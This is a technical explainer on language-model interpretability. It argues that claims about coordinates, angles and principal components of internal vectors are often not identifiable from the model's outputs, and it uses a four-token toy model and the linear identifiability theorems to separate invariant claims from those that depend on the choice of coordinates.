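# Interpretability claims that depend on an unidentified basis or metric

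## What do a language model's outputs leave open about its internal vectors?

A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and uses it to compute the probability of each possible next word. A vector can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry in the list. Interpretability research tries to work out what these vectors encode. Researchers report, for example, that one entry responds to a particular topic, that a certain direction in the space stands for gender, or that the directions for two unrelated concepts are at right angles. Such claims depend on a choice of axes, or on lengths and angles, and the model's behaviour may not determine either. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited observations would determine its value. For a language model, the observations are next-word probabilities, and much of the model's internal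 geometry is not identifiable from them.

Two language models can assign exactly the same probabilities to words after every text and still differ in the angles between their internal vectors. For example, two such models could have a vocabulary of only four words: king, queen and the French equivalents roi and reine. In the first model, the arrow from king to queen, which one might read as the direction for gender, is at a right angle to the arrow from king to roi, the direction for language. In the second, the same two arrows are 45 degrees apart. An analyst who had only one of the models might conclude that it keeps gender and language separate if it was the first, or that it mixes them if it was the second.

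### From a text to a probability

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For a text x, the layers of the network compute a final vector f(x), the *embedding* of the text (or context vector). The model also stores a vector g(y) for each token y, the token's *unembedding* (or token vector). To score a token, the model multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The result is the dot product f(x)·g(y), called the token's *logit*. For example, an embedding (2, 1) and an unembedding (1, 0) give a logit of 2×1 + 1×0 = 2.

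Logits can be negative and do not add up to one, so the model converts them into probabilities with the *softmax* function. It raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total over all tokens y′:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) showed that a wide family of networks has this form, including the language models GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT, as well as ordinary image classifiers. The function f can be arbitrarily complicated, and g is usually a look-up table.

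In the first of the two small models, the unembeddings are king (0, 0), queen (1, 0), roi (0, 1) and reine (1, 1). Suppose a text, perhaps the opening of a story about a French queen, has the embedding (2, 1). The four logits are then 0, 2, 1 and 3, and softmax turns them into probabilities of about 3%, 24%, 9% and 64%.

Dividing one probability by another makes the total under the fraction cancel. What remains, after taking a logarithm, is

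log [p(y | x) / p(y′ | x)] = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y′)).

The log-ratio is 2 for "queen" against "king" and 1 for "roi" against "king". All the information in the probabilities is in such log-ratios, so the outputs depend on the unembeddings only through their differences.

### Axes, lengths and angles

Writing a vector as numbers requires a set of axes. A *basis* is a set with just enough axes to describe every vector in the space, and the numbers are the vector's coordinates in that basis. The same vector has different coordinates in another basis, just as a town has different map references on two grids. The axes don't have to be perpendicular or use the same units.

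Defining lengths and angles also requires an *inner product* (or metric), a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number. The most familiar is the ordinary dot product. It gives u a length equal to the square root of u·u, and the cosine of the angle between u and v is u·v divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

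There are many other inner products. For example, we could weight the first coordinate four times as heavily as the second, so that the inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is 4ac + bd. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles under the dot product, but their cosine is 0.6 under this one. Both results are correct, each for its own inner product, and anyone who reports an angle has chosen an inner product, usually without saying so.

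The dot product in the softmax formula doesn't determine which inner product to use for comparing two embeddings or two unembeddings, because it always pairs an embedding with an unembedding. An analyst who computes the cosine between two vectors of the same kind is using a product that the model never computes at this last step.

### How to change the vectors and keep the outputs

Take the first model and replace every embedding (x, y) by (x, y − x). On its own this would alter the logits. Now also replace every unembedding (a, b) by (a + b, b). The new logit is

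x(a + b) + (y − x)b = xa + xb + yb − xb = xa + yb,

which is the old logit. The two changes cancel for every text and every token, and the result is the second model.

| Token | Unembedding, first model | Unembedding, second model | Logit in both | Probability in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 3% |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 24% |
| roi | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 9% |
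| reine | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 64% |

The table gives the logits for a text whose embedding is (2, 1) in the first model and (2, −1) in the second. The arrow from king to roi changes from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which makes it 41% longer and raises its cosine with the arrow from king to queen from 0 to 0.71. The second coordinate of the text's embedding changes sign, so someone who labelled that coordinate "French" and read a positive value as "yes" would read "yes" in the first model and "no" in the second. Similarity between texts can also change. A second text with the embedding (0, 1) keeps that embedding in the second model, but its cosine with the first text falls from 0.45 to −0.45.

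The general case needs a little matrix notation. A matrix A is a grid of numbers in which each row gives the recipe for one new coordinate. The matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) is the one that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x). It is invertible, meaning that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes it. The transpose Aᵀ swaps rows and columns, and for any vectors u and v it satisfies (Au)·v = u·(Aᵀv). Write A⁻ᵀ for the inverse of the transpose. If f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) = A⁻ᵀ g(y), then

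f′(x)·g′(y) = (A f(x))·(A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)·(Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g(y)) = f(x)·g(y).

Any invertible matrix A works, in any number of dimensions. The internal vectors of the smallest GPT-2 model have 768 dimensions, so A has 589,824 entries, and almost every choice of those entries makes A invertible.

A *function-preserving change* alters a model's internal vectors but leaves every output the same. In *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, Cain (2026) made such a change to a small trained network that classifies handwritten digits, applying an invertible map to its hidden vectors and putting the compensating inverse into the layer that takes them as input. Every prediction stayed the same, and the logits moved by at most about 0.000015, which is rounding error.

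Cain also works out how the change affects angles. Applying A to the embeddings and then taking dot products gives the same numbers as leaving the embeddings alone and using a different inner product, u·(Gv), where G = AᵀA. Every possible inner product has this form for some invertible A, so an unidentified basis and an unidentified metric are two descriptions of the same problem. One can fix the dot product and vary the coordinates, or fix the coordinates and vary the inner product, and the outputs are consistent with every choice. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) conclude in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a quantity that varies under a function-preserving change is a property of one particular parameterisation, not of the model.

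Embeddings and unembeddings transform differently here, and so do the directions built from them. A difference between two embeddings, called a *displacement*, is multiplied by A, while a difference between two unembeddings is multiplied by A⁻ᵀ. A difference between two unembeddings is one example of a *readout*, a linear function that takes an embedding and returns a number, in this case a log-ratio of two probabilities. The gender and language arrows of the small models are readouts. Displacements and readouts are stored as lists of the same length, so it is easy to compare them as though they were the same kind of object.

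Adding the same vector c to every unembedding also leaves the probabilities unchanged. Each logit for a text x rises by f(x)·c, the same amount for every token, and the rise cancels when softmax divides by the total. With c = (1, 1), the unembeddings of the first model become (1, 1), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2), and the logits for the embedding (2, 1) become 3, 5, 4 and 6. The probabilities and the differences between unembeddings stay the same, but the cosine between the unembeddings of queen and roi rises from 0 to 0.8. This is one reason to state claims about unembeddings in terms of differences. In the formula above, adding a constant vector to every embedding would change the probabilities, because it raises the logits of different tokens by different amounts. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two changes in one formula, which subtracts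 a constant vector from all unembeddings, then applies an invertible matrix to them and its inverse transpose to the embeddings. The probabilities stay the same for any choice of constant and matrix.

### Why nothing wilder is possible

As shown above, two models with identical outputs can have embeddings that differ by a linear transformation. Roeder and colleagues proved that, under a fairly mild condition, the embeddings cannot differ by a curved distortion, a result called *linear identifiability*. If they could, straight lines and flat subspaces would mean no more than angles do.

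The condition is called the *diversity condition*. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) states it using an arbitrary reference token y₀. A model satisfies the condition if its embeddings span the whole representation space and the differences g(y) − g(y₀) do too. Vectors span a space if every vector in it is a weighted sum of them. The first small model satisfies the condition because, with king as the reference token, the differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) span the plane, and so do the embeddings (2, 1) and (0, 1) of the two texts.

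Now take two models with the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions d, and let one of them satisfy the condition. If they assign the same probability to every token after every text, then there is a single invertible matrix A such that, for all texts and all tokens,

f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) − g′(y₀) = A⁻ᵀ (g(y) − g(y₀)).

The proof is short. Equal probabilities mean equal log-ratios, so f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)) is the same number in both models. Choose d tokens whose differences from y₀ span the space in the first model, and make these differences the columns of a square matrix L. The same tokens in the second model give a matrix L′. The d equations together read

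Lᵀ f(x) = L′ᵀ f′(x).

L is invertible because its columns span the space, so f(x) = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ f′(x). The matrix L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ is the same for every text x. It is also invertible, because otherwise the embeddings f(x) could not span the space, as we assume they do. Its inverse is A, so f′(x) = A f(x). Substituting this into the equal log-ratios, and again using the assumption that the embeddings span the space, gives the rule for the unembeddings.

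In the running example, the calculation is two linear equations. The outputs give log-ratios of 2 for queen against king and 1 for roi against king. In the first model, the corresponding differences between token vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the text vector is (2, 1). In the second, they are (1, 0) and (1, 1), so the first coordinate is 2 and the two coordinates add up to 1, which makes the text vector (2, −1). Once the token vectors are chosen, the probabilities determine the text vectors, but they leave the choice of token vectors open.

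Roeder and colleagues' original theorem required the square matrices of both models to be invertible, while the version above requires this of only one. They also related the unembeddings themselves by a matrix, which overlooks the constant shift. Adding (1, 1) to every token's unembedding moves king away from the origin, and no matrix can do that. Relating the differences between unembeddings instead fixes this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) state the theorem as an equivalence in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*: two models of the same size, one of them diverse, have the same probabilities exactly when such a matrix exists.

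Diversity requires at least d + 1 tokens, and language models have far more. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider it easily satisfied in GPT-2, which has roughly 50,000 tokens. Roeder and colleagues note that randomly drawn weights satisfy it with probability one. Neither point proves that a given trained model satisfies it, since training could in principle push the token vectors into a smaller subspace. The model's outputs would then not constrain the part of an embedding that is orthogonal to every difference between token vectors.

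Roeder and colleagues also looked for the linear relation in trained networks. They used canonical correlation, which measures the best linear match between two sets of vectors and equals 1 when the match is perfect. On an artificial task with 18 classes, designed to satisfy all the assumptions, the correlation between two separately trained networks rose to its maximum during training. For networks trained to match patches of photographs, it rose with the amount of data and the size of the network. They also compared four published sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layers were more strongly correlated than three earlier ones.

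The GPT-2 comparison is consistent with the theorem but does not test it, because the four models differ in width and in their predictions, and the theorem does not apply to such models. The method also begins by keeping only the directions along which the vectors vary most, and those directions depend on the inner product.

### Where the theorem stops

Most current language models rescale the final vector to a fixed length just before comparing it with the unembeddings. This narrows the freedom, because all embeddings then lie on a sphere. The matrix A of the running example would stretch that sphere into an ellipsoid. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that someone who knows about the rescaling can rule out such matrices, leaving only a rotation or reflection undetermined if the embeddings cover the sphere well enough. Rotations and reflections preserve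 all lengths and angles but move the axes, so cosines would be fixed in such a model but individual coordinates would not.

This is a real restriction, but it depends on an extra premise. From the outputs alone, one can infer only that the logits lie on some ellipsoid. One must also assume that the right coordinates are those in which the ellipsoid is round. Many rescaling layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned factor afterwards, so the vectors that meet the unembeddings do not lie on a sphere unless the analyst counts those factors as part of the unembeddings. Carlini and colleagues met the same two limits in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), when they reconstructed the last layer of several open-source models from their outputs. They showed that reconstruction up to a rotation or reflection is possible in principle, but had an efficient method only for the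 weaker result.

The theorem also assumes that the two models share a vocabulary. Models that split text into different tokens assign probabilities to different sets of tokens, so they cannot have the same outputs in the sense the theorem requires. Marconato and colleagues hypothesize that a similar result holds for the tokens that two models have in common.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) note that the assumption of exact agreement almost never holds for independently trained models, even when they learn from the same data. The 2025 paper proves that two models' probabilities can be nearly equal, by the usual measure, without their embeddings being nearly linearly related.

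These results apply only to the last layer, because the proof relies on the step from embedding to logit being linear. Vectors in earlier layers go through nonlinear processing before they reach the output, so equal probabilities put no comparable constraint on them. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) do prove an approximate result for earlier layers, provided that the later layers hardly stretch or shrink small distances. They acknowledge that this condition is difficult to check in a real network.

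## Which claims stay true when the coordinates are changed?

A model's outputs can determine whether a claim is true only if the claim is *invariant*, meaning that its truth value stays the same under every change to the model that preserves its function. "The directions for gender and language are at right angles" is true of one of the two small models and false of the other, although their outputs are identical, so it is not invariant. Measurement theorists developed the same test for invariance in the mid-twentieth century for quantities such as temperature, whose numerical values depend on the choice of scale.

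### "Twice as hot"

If it was 10 degrees Celsius yesterday and is 20 today, the temperature in Celsius has doubled. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, a ratio of only 1.36.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed while still representing the same measurements. For the hardness of minerals, only the order matters, so any change that preserves the order is allowed. For Celsius and Fahrenheit, the unit and the zero point are both conventions, so one may multiply every value by a constant and add another. For length, only the unit is a convention, so one may only multiply. Stevens considers a statistic appropriate for a scale if the permitted changes leave it invariant. Calling one temperature twice another is therefore meaningless in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but "twice" makes sense for periods of time,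 and probably for temperatures counted from absolute zero.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth value stays the same under all permitted changes of scale. Suppes had already sketched this definition in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (1959). In Suppes and Zinnes's example, the maximum temperatures on two successive days are 100 and 110 degrees Fahrenheit. The ratio of the second to the first is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius. A ratio of differences stays the same, because subtracting one temperature from another cancels the zero point and dividing one difference by another cancels the unit. If three days reach 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second on both scales.

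They add that whether an operation is acceptable depends on the statement in which it occurs. Comparing the average temperatures of January and February requires adding temperatures, and the comparison is meaningful. But if we ask whether the temperatures of two days add up to more than that of a third, the answer depends on the scale. Similarly, the dot product of an embedding and a difference of unembeddings is a log-ratio of probabilities, so function-preserving changes don't affect it. Those same changes can give the dot product of two embeddings almost any value.

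Dzhafarov, in *Empirical Meaningfulness, Measurement-Dependent Constants, and Dimensional Analysis*, objects that the test rules out too much. Any unambiguous statement that fails it can pass once it is rewritten to include the constants it depends on. For the small models, the missing constant is the inner product. If the dot product of two unembeddings (a, b) and (c, d) in the second model is replaced by ac − ad − bc + 2bd, the arrow from king to queen, (1, 0), and the arrow from king to roi, (1, 1), are at right angles, as they are in the first model under the dot product. An analyst who names the inner product has made a claim that is either true or false. But the choice of inner product still needs a justification, because the outputs give no reason to prefer this formula to the dot product, just as the weather gives no reason to prefer Fahrenheit.

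### What a claim has to specify

An analysis of a language model usually takes several steps, and any of them can introduce a dependence on the coordinates. Suppose a researcher averages the embeddings of texts about women, subtracts the average for texts about men, does this once in English and once in French, and claims that the two differences are parallel. Yao and colleagues would ask the researcher for four things:

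- A group of changes, which is the set of transformations that count as mere redescription. Here it is all invertible linear maps.
- A kind of object, together with the rule by which it transforms. Here it is a pair of displacements, and a change A multiplies each of them by A.
- An equivariant procedure, whose result changes exactly as the vectors do. Subtracting averages qualifies, because multiplying every embedding by A also multiplies the averages and their difference by A.
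- An invariant predicate, a property that the object keeps when it transforms. "Parallel" qualifies, and "at a cosine of 0.9" does not.

A single step that depends on the coordinates is enough to make the claim depend on them too. For example, the researcher might replace the subtraction with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. "Parallel" would still be an invariant predicate, but the procedure would no longer be equivariant, because stretching the space can change which direction has the most variance. In the first small model, the four unembeddings form a square and vary equally in all directions. In the second, they form a slanted parallelogram, and one direction accounts for 87% of the variance.

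Some procedures give different results even under rotations. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, examined parallel analysis, which estimates how many principal components of a dataset stand out from noise. It shuffles each coordinate's values independently across the data and keeps the leading components that have more variance than their counterparts in the shuffled data. A rotation leaves the variances of the real components unchanged, but it changes the coordinates that are shuffled, and therefore the variances used for comparison. Karasan applied function-preserving rotations to five language models and recounted the components for 1,200 retrieved passages. In a control that kept the real variances exactly the same, 1,141 of the counts changed. The count also fed into a yes-or-no judgement of whether a passage contained the evidence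 for an answer. In the full method, the rotations changed that judgement in a median of 26% of cases, while repeating the shuffles with new random numbers changed it in none.

Yao and colleagues require the group to contain every function-preserving change that the architecture allows. Otherwise, a researcher could easily satisfy their conditions by declaring a very small group. If no change counts as redescription, for example, every statement about coordinates passes. Yao and colleagues also measure the strength of a claim by the largest group under which it stays true.

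Different parts of a network allow different changes of coordinates. A transformer's attention layers compute scores by taking dot products between the query vector at one position in the text and the key vectors at others. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these scores unchanged, as it does for embeddings and unembeddings. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates in the queries and keys to record word order. This restricts the allowed changes, but one can still rescale each pair separately, which is enough to change cosines.

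Yao and colleagues discuss KeyDiff, which uses cosines between keys to decide which ones to drop from memory. KeyDiff can drop different keys for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that the method works well in practice, but they do dispute that the cosines explain why. They propose replacing the cosines with an invariant measure, the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces another.

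### Displacements and readouts

A steering vector is a displacement that a researcher adds to an embedding to change the model's behaviour. A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict some property from the embeddings, and its weights are a readout. Researchers often compare the two by cosine similarity, or add a probe's weights to an embedding as if they were a steering vector.

The two small models have identical outputs, but the same intervention can affect them differently. The readout for queen against king is (1, 0) in both models. Suppose an analyst adds it to the embedding of the story about the French queen, hoping to make the continuation more feminine without changing anything else. In the first model, the logits of queen and reine rise by 1, and the two French words together keep their 73% of the probability. In the second model, the logits of queen and roi rise by 1 and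 that of reine rises by 2, so the share of the French words goes up to 88%.

Converting readouts into nonzero displacements requires something beyond the coordinate-free facts. Suppose an equivariant rule assigns the displacement (x, y) to the readout (1, 0). The change from the first model to the second sends a readout (a, b) to (a + b, b), which leaves (1, 0) unchanged, so the rule must give the same displacement before and after. But the change sends (x, y) to (x, y − x), so x must be 0. A second change doubles the second coordinate of every embedding and halves that of every unembedding. It also leaves (1, 0) unchanged, but it sends (0, y) to (0, 2y), so y must be 0. The rule can therefore assign only the zero displacement. Yao and colleagues prove this for every space of two or more dimensions.

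An inner product pairs each readout with a displacement. If the inner product of u and v is u·(Gv), the readout w is paired with G⁻¹w, because the inner product of any embedding u with G⁻¹w is u·w, the value of the readout. Under the dot product, the readout (1, 1) corresponds to the displacement (1, 1). If the inner product of (a, b) and (c, d) is instead 4ac + bd, the same readout corresponds to (0.25, 1), which points in a different direction. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) concludes that steering by adding a probe's weights directly to an embedding is valid only if the geometry is Euclidean, and otherwise may alter concepts that the analyst meant to leave unchanged.

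Two common concept directions transform differently when the coordinates change. The difference Δ between the average vectors of two classes is a displacement, so a change A turns it into AΔ. The Fisher discriminant, a standard recipe for telling the classes apart, is Σ⁻¹Δ, where the matrix Σ records how much the vectors vary within each class. The same change turns Σ into AΣAᵀ, so Σ⁻¹Δ becomes A⁻ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ, which is how a readout transforms. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of blends of the two, (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ, in the middle layers of three language models. For truthfulness and sentiment, steering worked best with blends closer to Δ than the one that worked best for reading the concept.

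The blends depend on the coordinates, because adding λI reintroduces the dot product, and the identity matrix I does not transform as Σ does. The exact position of the best blend therefore depends on the coordinates as well as the model. Sadeghi and Becker did respect the difference between displacements and probes when they carried directions from one model to another. They sent displacements through a linear map fitted from the first model to the second, and probes through the transpose of the map fitted in the reverse direction.

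The product of a readout with a displacement is invariant, and it is enough for many purposes. In the second small model, the displacement (1, −1) raises the log-ratio of queen to king by 1 and leaves that of roi to king unchanged. The displacement (0, 1) raises the log-ratio of roi to king by 1 and leaves that of queen to king unchanged. So the gender readout (1, 0) detects only the gender displacement, and the language readout (1, 1) detects only the language displacement, even though the two readouts are 45 degrees apart and the two displacements are 135 degrees apart. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) make this point in general for features that add up linearly in a layer, in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. To read one feature without interference from another, its readout must be nearly orthogonal to the other feature's displacement, but the two features' displacements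 may be far from orthogonal to each other.

### Sorting common claims

The table sorts common claims about last-layer vectors by whether they stay true when the coordinates are changed. Rotations and reflections have their own column because they may be the only coordinate changes still allowed in a model that rescales its final vectors to a fixed length.

| Subject of the claim | Any invertible map | Rotations and reflections | Reason |
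|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (up to a shared constant) and the tokens that a displacement promotes | Survives | Survives | A and A⁻ᵀ cancel |
| Linear separability | Survives | Survives | If w separates two sets of embeddings, A⁻ᵀw gives the same scores |
| Rank and span | Survives | Survives | Independent vectors stay independent |
| Containment and intersection of subspaces | Survives | Survives | A vector in both subspaces goes to a vector in both images |
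| Parallelism | Survives | Survives | If u = kv, then Au = kAv |
| Length ratios along one line | Survives | Survives | The factor k stays the same |
| Canonical correlation | Survives | Survives | It searches over all readouts, and A only relabels them |
| Single coordinates | Fails | Fails | A mixes the coordinates |
| Norms (lengths) | Fails | Survives | A can stretch a vector |
| Cosines and orthogonality | Fails | Survives | A can stretch some directions more than others |
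| Nearest neighbours | Fails | Survives | Uneven stretching can reorder distances |
| Principal components | Fails | Survives | Uneven stretching changes where the variance is greatest |
| Angles between subspaces | Fails | Survives | They depend on the angles between vectors |
| Centred kernel alignment | Fails | Survives | It uses dot products between embeddings |

When the vectors are rotated, their principal components rotate with them. Centred kernel alignment compares two networks by subtracting the average vector in each, taking the dot products between the vectors for every pair of inputs, and measuring how well the two sets of dot products agree. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), who proposed it for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, list its linear form as invariant only to rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. They chose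 this limited invariance for reasons related to training. Cain instead groups the measure with canonical correlation as one that tends to be stable under invertible maps.

Three entries are easy to check on the running example.

The displacement from the second text to the first is (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0) in the first model and (2, −1) − (0, 1) = (2, −2) in the second. It promotes the same tokens in both models, since adding it to any embedding raises the logits of queen and reine by 2 and leaves those of king and roi unchanged. However, the cosine between this displacement and the readout (1, 0) is 1 in the first model and 0.71 in the second.

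Parallelism holds in both models. The arrows from king to queen and from roi to reine are both (1, 0) in each model. The arrows from king to roi and from queen to reine are both (0, 1) in the first model and both (1, 1) in the second. The four words therefore form a parallelogram in each model, but it is a square only in the first.

Claims about nearest neighbours do not stay true when the coordinates are changed. In the first model, roi is at a distance of 1 from king and 1.41 from queen. In the second, these distances are swapped, so the closer of the two English words is queen instead of king.

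### One particular model

One could object that training produces one set of weights, not a family of equivalent ones. Anyone who has those weights can compute the cosine between two of their vectors. The result is a fact about those weights, even though another set with the same outputs has a different cosine.

Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the criterion only determines what such a statement describes, which is those weights and the training that produced them. To attribute the cosine to anything more general, a researcher must show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

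It helps to separate claims of three different scopes:

- "In this file, the readouts for gender and language are at right angles" is about one set of weights. It is enough for an engineer who wants to edit that file.
- "After every text, the ratio of the probabilities of queen and king equals that of reine and roi" is about the function. One can test it from the outputs without looking inside the model.
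- "Every model with these outputs stores the four words as a parallelogram" is about a whole class of models. Outputs alone do not support it. It also needs the linear identifiability theorem, with its assumptions about the vocabulary, the number of dimensions and diversity.

Under the theorem's assumptions, models with the same outputs differ at the last layer only by function-preserving changes. A claim about the last layer that stays true under every such change to one model therefore comes close to being a claim about all models with the same outputs. This reasoning doesn't extend to earlier layers, where another model may compute the same outputs in a different way that no change of coordinates can turn into the first model's computation. A claim about a middle layer can therefore stay true under every change of coordinates in one model but be false of another model with the same outputs.

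Claims about the weights may still be worth making. Kornblith and colleagues argue that lengths and angles carry real information because training is sensitive to them. Gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights in small steps, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the inputs can lead to a different network. Kornblith and colleagues also found that two image classifiers trained from different random starting weights had similar large principal components. There would be little reason to expect this similarity if the geometry were an accident of the coordinates.

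That is good evidence that training tends to produce certain geometries, at least in image classifiers. It doesn't show that a model's behaviour requires them, since a function-preserving change to the finished network can alter the geometry. The argument also doesn't support claims about single coordinates. In the simple cases that Kornblith and colleagues describe, such as linear networks, rotating the coordinates doesn't affect how gradient descent trains the network.

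### Invariant but empty

Passing the test does not make a claim informative. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that invariance is arguably necessary for meaningfulness but not sufficient, and Kornblith and colleagues prove a theorem that shows how uninformative an invariant quantity can be. If two networks each have at least as many dimensions as there are texts in the sample, and each network's vectors for those texts are linearly independent, then every similarity measure that ignores invertible maps gives both networks the same score. This is because an invertible map can send any set of independent vectors to any other such set of the same size. The two texts of the running example have independent embeddings in two dimensions, so replacing these embeddings with any other independent pair would not change any invariant measure computed from the two vectors alone. With 768 dimensions,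 the same can happen for up to 768 texts.

A property can also be readable without having any effect. Suppose the first small model had a third coordinate that recorded the length of the text, and every unembedding had a zero there. A probe could read the length perfectly, even after any invertible map, but no probability would depend on it. The diversity condition rules this case out at the last layer but not at earlier layers. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" for a probe if the probe weights it heavily but changing it barely affects the output.

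Testing whether a model uses what a probe can read therefore requires an intervention, and the result can depend on the choice of inner product. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that information becomes readable in a network before it has any causal effect. The test adds the probe's weight vector to the internal vector at a single place, on the grounds that this is the smallest push along the direction that the probe reads. That is true only if the dot product measures size. Under another inner product, the smallest push that raises the probe's score by the same amount would be different, and so could its effect on the output. If the push has no effect, the model may not be using the information, or the experimenter may have derived the wrong push from the probe.

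## How secure are claims about linear probes and subspaces?

Researchers often take a linear probe's high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the property the probe predicts, such as whether a text is in French. The score for a text is the dot product of the probe's weights with the text's embedding, plus a constant, and a positive score means "yes".

A linear probe's accuracy seems unaffected by a change of coordinates, because a change A gives every probe with weights w a partner with weights A⁻ᵀw and the same scores. These pairs include every probe in both models, so the best achievable accuracy is the same in both. If only one probe achieves the lowest training error, training finds that probe in one model and its partner in the other, and the two give the same scores on new texts.

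This argument assumes that an invertible matrix relates the two models, that training ignores the size of the weights, and that there are enough texts to single out one probe. In practice, any of these can fail.

### Directions that never reach the output

The linear identifiability theorem guarantees an invertible matrix only if one of the models satisfies the diversity condition and both have the same number of dimensions. Marconato and colleagues prove a version without these two requirements.

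The first small model with an unused third coordinate z is again useful here, with z now giving the length of the text in hundreds of words. Its embeddings span three dimensions, but the differences between its unembeddings span only two. Marconato and colleagues define a model's *effective complexity* as the number of dimensions that remain when one projects the span of the unembedding differences onto the span of the embeddings, so this model's effective complexity is two. One can also compute it from the outputs by counting the linearly independent rows of a table that has a row for every text, a column for every token, and each token's log-ratio to a fixed reference token as the entries.

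They prove that two models have the same next-token probabilities exactly when they are *extended-linearly equivalent*. This means that the models have the same effective complexity and that invertible linear maps relate the parts of their embeddings and unembedding differences that contribute to the logits. The other parts are unconstrained. An equivalent model could store z³ or a random number in the third coordinate, or have no third coordinate.

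The theorem separates the contributing part from the rest by perpendicular projection, which relies on the dot product. A different inner product can change which subspace counts as the contributing part, although the same displacements still leave every logit unchanged.

### All or none

Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. They consider a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", that one can append to any text s. A model *linearly represents* the question if there are a matrix Q and a vector c such that, for every text s,

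f(sq) = Q f(s) + c,

where sq is the text followed by the question. The equation only has to hold in the directions that matter for the chosen answer tokens. This property is called *relational linearity*, and it implies that a probe exists. After the question, the log-ratio of "yes" to "no" is

f(sq)·(g(yes) − g(no)) = f(s)·Qᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) + constant.

A probe with weights Qᵀ(g(yes) − g(no)) can therefore predict the model's answer from the embedding of the text alone, before the model receives the question.

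For example, suppose we append a question to a text, and the answer is "roi" if the text is in French and "king" if it is in English. Suppose also that this changes the embedding (x, y) to (0, 2y − 1) in the first small model. The log-ratio of "roi" to "king" is then 2y − 1, so the probe has weights (0, 2) and constant −1. In the second model, the same question changes (u, v) to (0, 2u + 2v − 1), so the probe has weights (2, 2) and the same constant. Both probes give the story about the French queen a score of 1.

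The main theorem is that if one model linearly represents a question (a property called relational linearity), so does every model with the same outputs, provided that the answer tokens and the probe's weights involve only the contributing parts of the vectors. Models that satisfy the diversity condition always meet this requirement. When it is met, two properties that follow from relational linearity also hold in all of the equivalent models or in none. The first is that a linear probe can predict the model's own answers. The second is that a particular subspace carries the answer, as when the subspace containing the difference between "Rome" and "Roma" shows whether a text is in English or Italian.

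The proviso matters in the model with the third coordinate. Suppose we ask whether a text is long, with "queen" meaning yes and "king" meaning no, and the question changes the embedding from (x, y, z) to (z − 1, 0, 0). A probe that reads the third coordinate predicts every answer. If we then delete that coordinate from all the vectors, every output stays the same, including the answers about length, but no probe can recover the length unless x and y happen to determine it. A transformer could work like this because its attention layers can use information from the text when processing the question, so the last-layer vector for the text doesn't need to contain the information to answer every later question.

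### Why are parallel lines so common?

Parallelism is less secure than relational linearity. Suppose this time that the embeddings use only the first two of three coordinates, and that the unembeddings of king, queen and roi have a third coordinate of 0, while reine is at (1, 1, 5). The arrow from king to queen is (1, 0, 0) and the arrow from roi to reine is (1, 0, 5), so their cosine is only 0.20. The arrows are still parallel in the first two coordinates, and the 5 has no effect on any output.

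Marconato and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If two differences between unembeddings are parallel within the contributing subspace of one model, the corresponding differences are parallel within the contributing subspace of every equivalent model. Their components outside the subspace can point in any direction. In terms of outputs, parallelism within the subspace means that the log-ratio for one pair of tokens is a fixed multiple of the log-ratio for the other pair after every text.

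However, researchers seem to observe more parallelism than this theorem guarantees. They often see parallel lines when they plot embeddings or unembeddings along the principal components. Marconato and colleagues point out that large distortions outside the contributing subspace would dominate the variance, so the plots would mostly show those distortions. The distortions must therefore be small in the models that people have examined, although a model with large ones could produce the same outputs.

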